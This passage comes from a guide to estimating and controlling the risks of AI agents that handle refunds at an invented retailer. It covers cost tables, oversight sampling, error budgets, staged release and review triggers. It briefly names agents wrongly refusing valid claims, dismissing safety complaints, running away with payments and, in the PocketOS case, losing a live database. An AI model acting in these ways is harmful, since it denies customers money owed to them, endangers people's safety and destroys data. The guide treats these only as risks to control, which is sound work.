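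| Runaway payment agent | Once in 2 to 10 years, 1 to 8 hours | €1,500 to €60,000 | Customers have to return money |
| Letter reveals another person's purchases | Once in 1 to 10 years | €500 to €50,000, plus a possible fine | Loss of privacy |
| Agent dismisses a safety complaint | No basis for an estimate | Unknown | Injury or death |

The wrong refusals show why the map needs the last column. At twenty refusals a day and €60 each, the retailer owes customers €438,000 a year. If only 5% of these customers complain and get their money, it pays €21,900. In its accounts this looks like a small problem, or even a saving of €416,100, but customers bear the loss, and a consumer association or a regulator could discover it. Mohanty describes how agent failures can grow from harm to individuals into business disruption and then into harm to society. A map that contained only the retailer's own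 costs would miss the harm to individuals, where that sequence begins.

The retailer shouldn't invent a figure for the safety complaint just to complete the table. It can remove most of this risk by having trained staff answer all such complaints, but the agents still have to recognise them.

### Where responsibility and oversight appear on the map

The map has no separate row for unclear responsibility or weak oversight, because they mostly affect how often the other risks occur and how much they cost. If an owner has someone read a sample of decisions every day, the retailer finds a policy-file error after one day instead of five, and the yearly cost falls from €120,000 to €24,000. Better oversight can also let fewer errors through. The reviewer caught 11 of the 20 planted errors, so nearly half of the wrong large refunds may reach customers.

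A direct breach of a legal duty is the exception. If a refusal letter reveals a flatmate's purchases and nobody has the job of reporting this to the regulator within the required 72 hours, the retailer can break the law even if the letter did no further harm. The maximum fine is €10 million or 2% of worldwide yearly turnover, whichever is higher, though a small retailer would normally pay far less. Once the AI Act's oversight duties for high-risk systems apply, a company that ignores them breaks the law even if its agent never makes a mistake. Duties like these need their own rows, because finding errors faster doesn't fulfil them.

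### Double counting and false precision

If the retailer added a row called "weak oversight, €96,000", it would count part of the policy-file loss twice. Double counting can also happen when one event fits two rows. For example, a wrong 14-day return window is a policy-file error that also causes 1,800 wrong refusals in five days. The retailer should give this error its own row and base the figure of 20 refusals a day on ordinary weeks only.

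Payments from the vendor or an insurer also belong in a separate calculation, because they change who bears a loss but not how often it happens. The contract caps the vendor's payments at €18,000 a year.

The figure of €438,000 is based on a guess that the agents wrongly refuse 20 valid claims a day. With 10 it would be €219,000, and with 30 it would be €657,000. A range of €0.2 million to €0.7 million reflects this uncertainty better and is precise enough to show that refusals need a check.

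The rows aren't independent either. A worse version of the model could increase both undeserved payments and wrong refusals in the same week, and the reviewer, who sees only payments, would be busier than usual. So the retailer should also work out what one bad month would cost.

### The same work done by people

The map shows what the service can cost, but not whether the retailer would be better off without it, since employees would make mistakes too. To compare employees with the agents, the retailer gives employees 500 old claims whose correct outcome is known, without showing them the agents' decisions. They get 10 wrong, or 2%, but with a sample of this size, their true error rate could be anywhere from about 1.1% to 3.6%. The agents and the payment check leave 32 wrong decisions a day, or 1.6%, which is within that range, so the test can't show who is more accurate.

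The cost of the work differs much more. At three minutes per claim, people would need 100 hours a day, which would cost about €1.02 million a year at €28 an hour. The service takes about eight hours of staff time a day, which costs €82,000 a year, and the vendor, IT staff and test systems cost another €80,000 a year. It therefore saves about €860,000 a year.

Clerks would also probably question an outdated policy sooner, so the mistake might last only a day. Even if the retailer counts the whole policy-file loss and all the money owed for wrong refusals against the agents, €558,000 in total, and assumes that clerks would cause neither, the agent service is still about €300,000 cheaper. With the highest estimates for both, the losses rise to €1.14 million and the service costs more than the clerks. The choice therefore depends on whether the retailer can keep these two losses near or below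 their middle estimates.

The retailer should also consider ordinary software. IMDA notes that fixed workflows serve some purposes better than agents. If a program with fixed rules could decide 1,200 simple claims a day and people decided the other 800, staff would cost about €409,000 a year. That is roughly €250,000 more than the agents, but customers couldn't get a refund by arguing with the program. It would still read the policy file, so it would make the same mistake when the file is out of date.

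### Setting limits and choosing controls

The managing director should set the limits before seeing the final figures, because it is tempting to loosen a limit that the service has failed to meet. At the invented retailer, no agent may answer a safety complaint and no legal duty may go unassigned, whatever the savings. No single event may cost more than €50,000, and the service may wrongly refuse at most 10 valid claims a day. IMDA advises companies to decide whether the risk that remains after all controls is tolerable, but doesn't suggest how to set the threshold.

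The service currently fails two of these limits, since a five-day policy-file error costs €60,000 and the agents wrongly refuse 20 claims a day. The retailer compares four controls by the loss each would avoid if it were the only one added:

| Control | Cost a year | Loss avoided a year | Loss avoided per euro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check refusals against the published terms before sending the letter | €10,200 | €350,400 | 34 |
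| Check payments against the published terms instead of the policy file | €5,000 | €96,000 | 19 |
| Read 100 random decisions a day | €22,500 | €96,000 | 4 |
| Limit automatic refunds to 50 an hour | €51,100 | €35,200 | 0.7 |

The first row assumes that the check catches 16 of the 20 wrong refusals a day, and that a person spends an hour a day on the claims it stops. The check is the best control only if the retailer counts what it owes its customers. In the retailer's own accounts, the check avoids €17,520 a year in complaint costs, but the retailer pays hundreds of thousands of euros in valid refunds because of it. A manager who ranked controls by the company's own savings would probably reject it.

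The retailer can't add up the third column, because some controls prevent the same loss. Checking payments against the published terms reduces the policy-file loss from €120,000 to €24,000. Reading 100 decisions a day would then save at most another €19,200, which is less than it costs. After choosing a control, the retailer has to recalculate how much each remaining control would save.

Some controls belong in the service even if they reduce expected loss only slightly. One example is a backup that the agents can't delete, which the retailer may never need.

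### Releasing the service in stages

The retailer starts with its two new checks and has the agents prepare every decision for a person to confirm. After a month without a serious problem, the agents pay claims of up to €30 without confirmation, and later up to €100. Sure suggests about 90 days for a first evaluation, from defining the agent's limits to recording a decision to approve it, restrict it, fix it first or reject it.

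The retailer can use an error budget, the number of mistakes a service may make in a given period, to decide when to move between stages. Telukunta and colleagues borrow this idea from the engineers who run large websites. If the retailer wants 99% of its 2,000 daily decisions to be right, the budget is 20 errors a day, or 600 in 30 days. The agents get more freedom while enough of the budget remains and less as it runs out.

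The check on refusals cuts the service's errors from 32 to 16 a day, or 480 a month, which is within its monthly error budget. Without the check, the service uses up that budget on the 19th day. A fault that wrongly affects 200 claims a day would use up a full month's budget in three days.

The budget counts only the errors that somebody finds, so reading 100 random decisions a day is worth the time. Over 30 days, the reader sees 3,000 decisions and should find about 24 errors if the error rate is 0.8%, which is within budget, or 48 if it is 1.6%. Somebody outside the project should draw the sample, because the team running the service gets more freedom for its agents when it finds fewer mistakes. The budget also treats a €20 error like a €2,000 one, so it can't replace the fixed limits on safety complaints and legal duties.

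### What reopens the map

IMDA recommends that companies define in advance which changes start a new review, since a change to one agent can affect others connected to it. The retailer reopens its map when:

- **The vendor installs a new model.** The retailer measures the error rates again on old claims and repeats the planted-error test.
- **An agent gets a new tool or a wider permission.** The worst possible loss may rise even if the error rate stays the same.
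- **Someone adds a link.** If a supplier's agent starts to read the order database, a wrong entry can spread outside the company.
- **Something goes wrong, or nearly does.** The retailer compares how long the problem lasted with the estimate on the map.
- **The legal situation changes**, for example because the retailer starts selling in another country.

The map also needs a fixed review date, because some changes happen gradually, with no single event to mark them. If claims grow by 3% a month, they will be about 43% higher after a year, and the reviewers will no longer have enough time.

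After a serious incident, the retailer returns to the first stage, in which people confirm every decision. The October practices from NIST, NSA and CISA likewise recommend strengthening and checking containment before agents resume work.

### How a map fails

Suppose the retailer approves the service in January because the map lists a daily sample as a control and puts the policy-file loss at €24,000 a year. In March, the clerk who reads the sample moves to another department, and nobody takes over or updates the map. In June, the returns policy changes, but the policy file still contains the old terms. The check that should compare payments with the published terms has also stopped working, because the web page with the terms has moved. By the time someone notices, seven days later, the retailer has lost €84,000.

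The map was roughly right in January, but it treated the controls as permanent. Telukunta and colleagues report from their own work with company agents that emergency stops and rollbacks stayed useful only when staff practised them regularly. The map should therefore show the date when somebody last saw each control work. If that date is more than three months old, the retailer should calculate the loss as if the control didn't exist.

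People can also fill in a map to fit a decision they have already made. A manager who wants to get under the €50,000 limit can reduce the expected duration of a policy-file error from five days to four, which lowers the estimated loss to €48,000. No one could prove that four days is wrong. The retailer should keep the first estimate on record, note who changed it and why, and every three months compare the map with what happened. If it expected one to four policy-file errors a year and has had four by June, the estimate was too low.

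Some failures won't be on the map, because the retailer can't list every sequence of events that could cause one. Before April 2026, hardly anyone at a company like PocketOS would have listed the chain of events through which PocketOS lost its live database. The retailer should therefore keep part of its budget for controls that work whatever the cause, such as narrow permissions, backups the agents can't reach and an owner who can stop the service.
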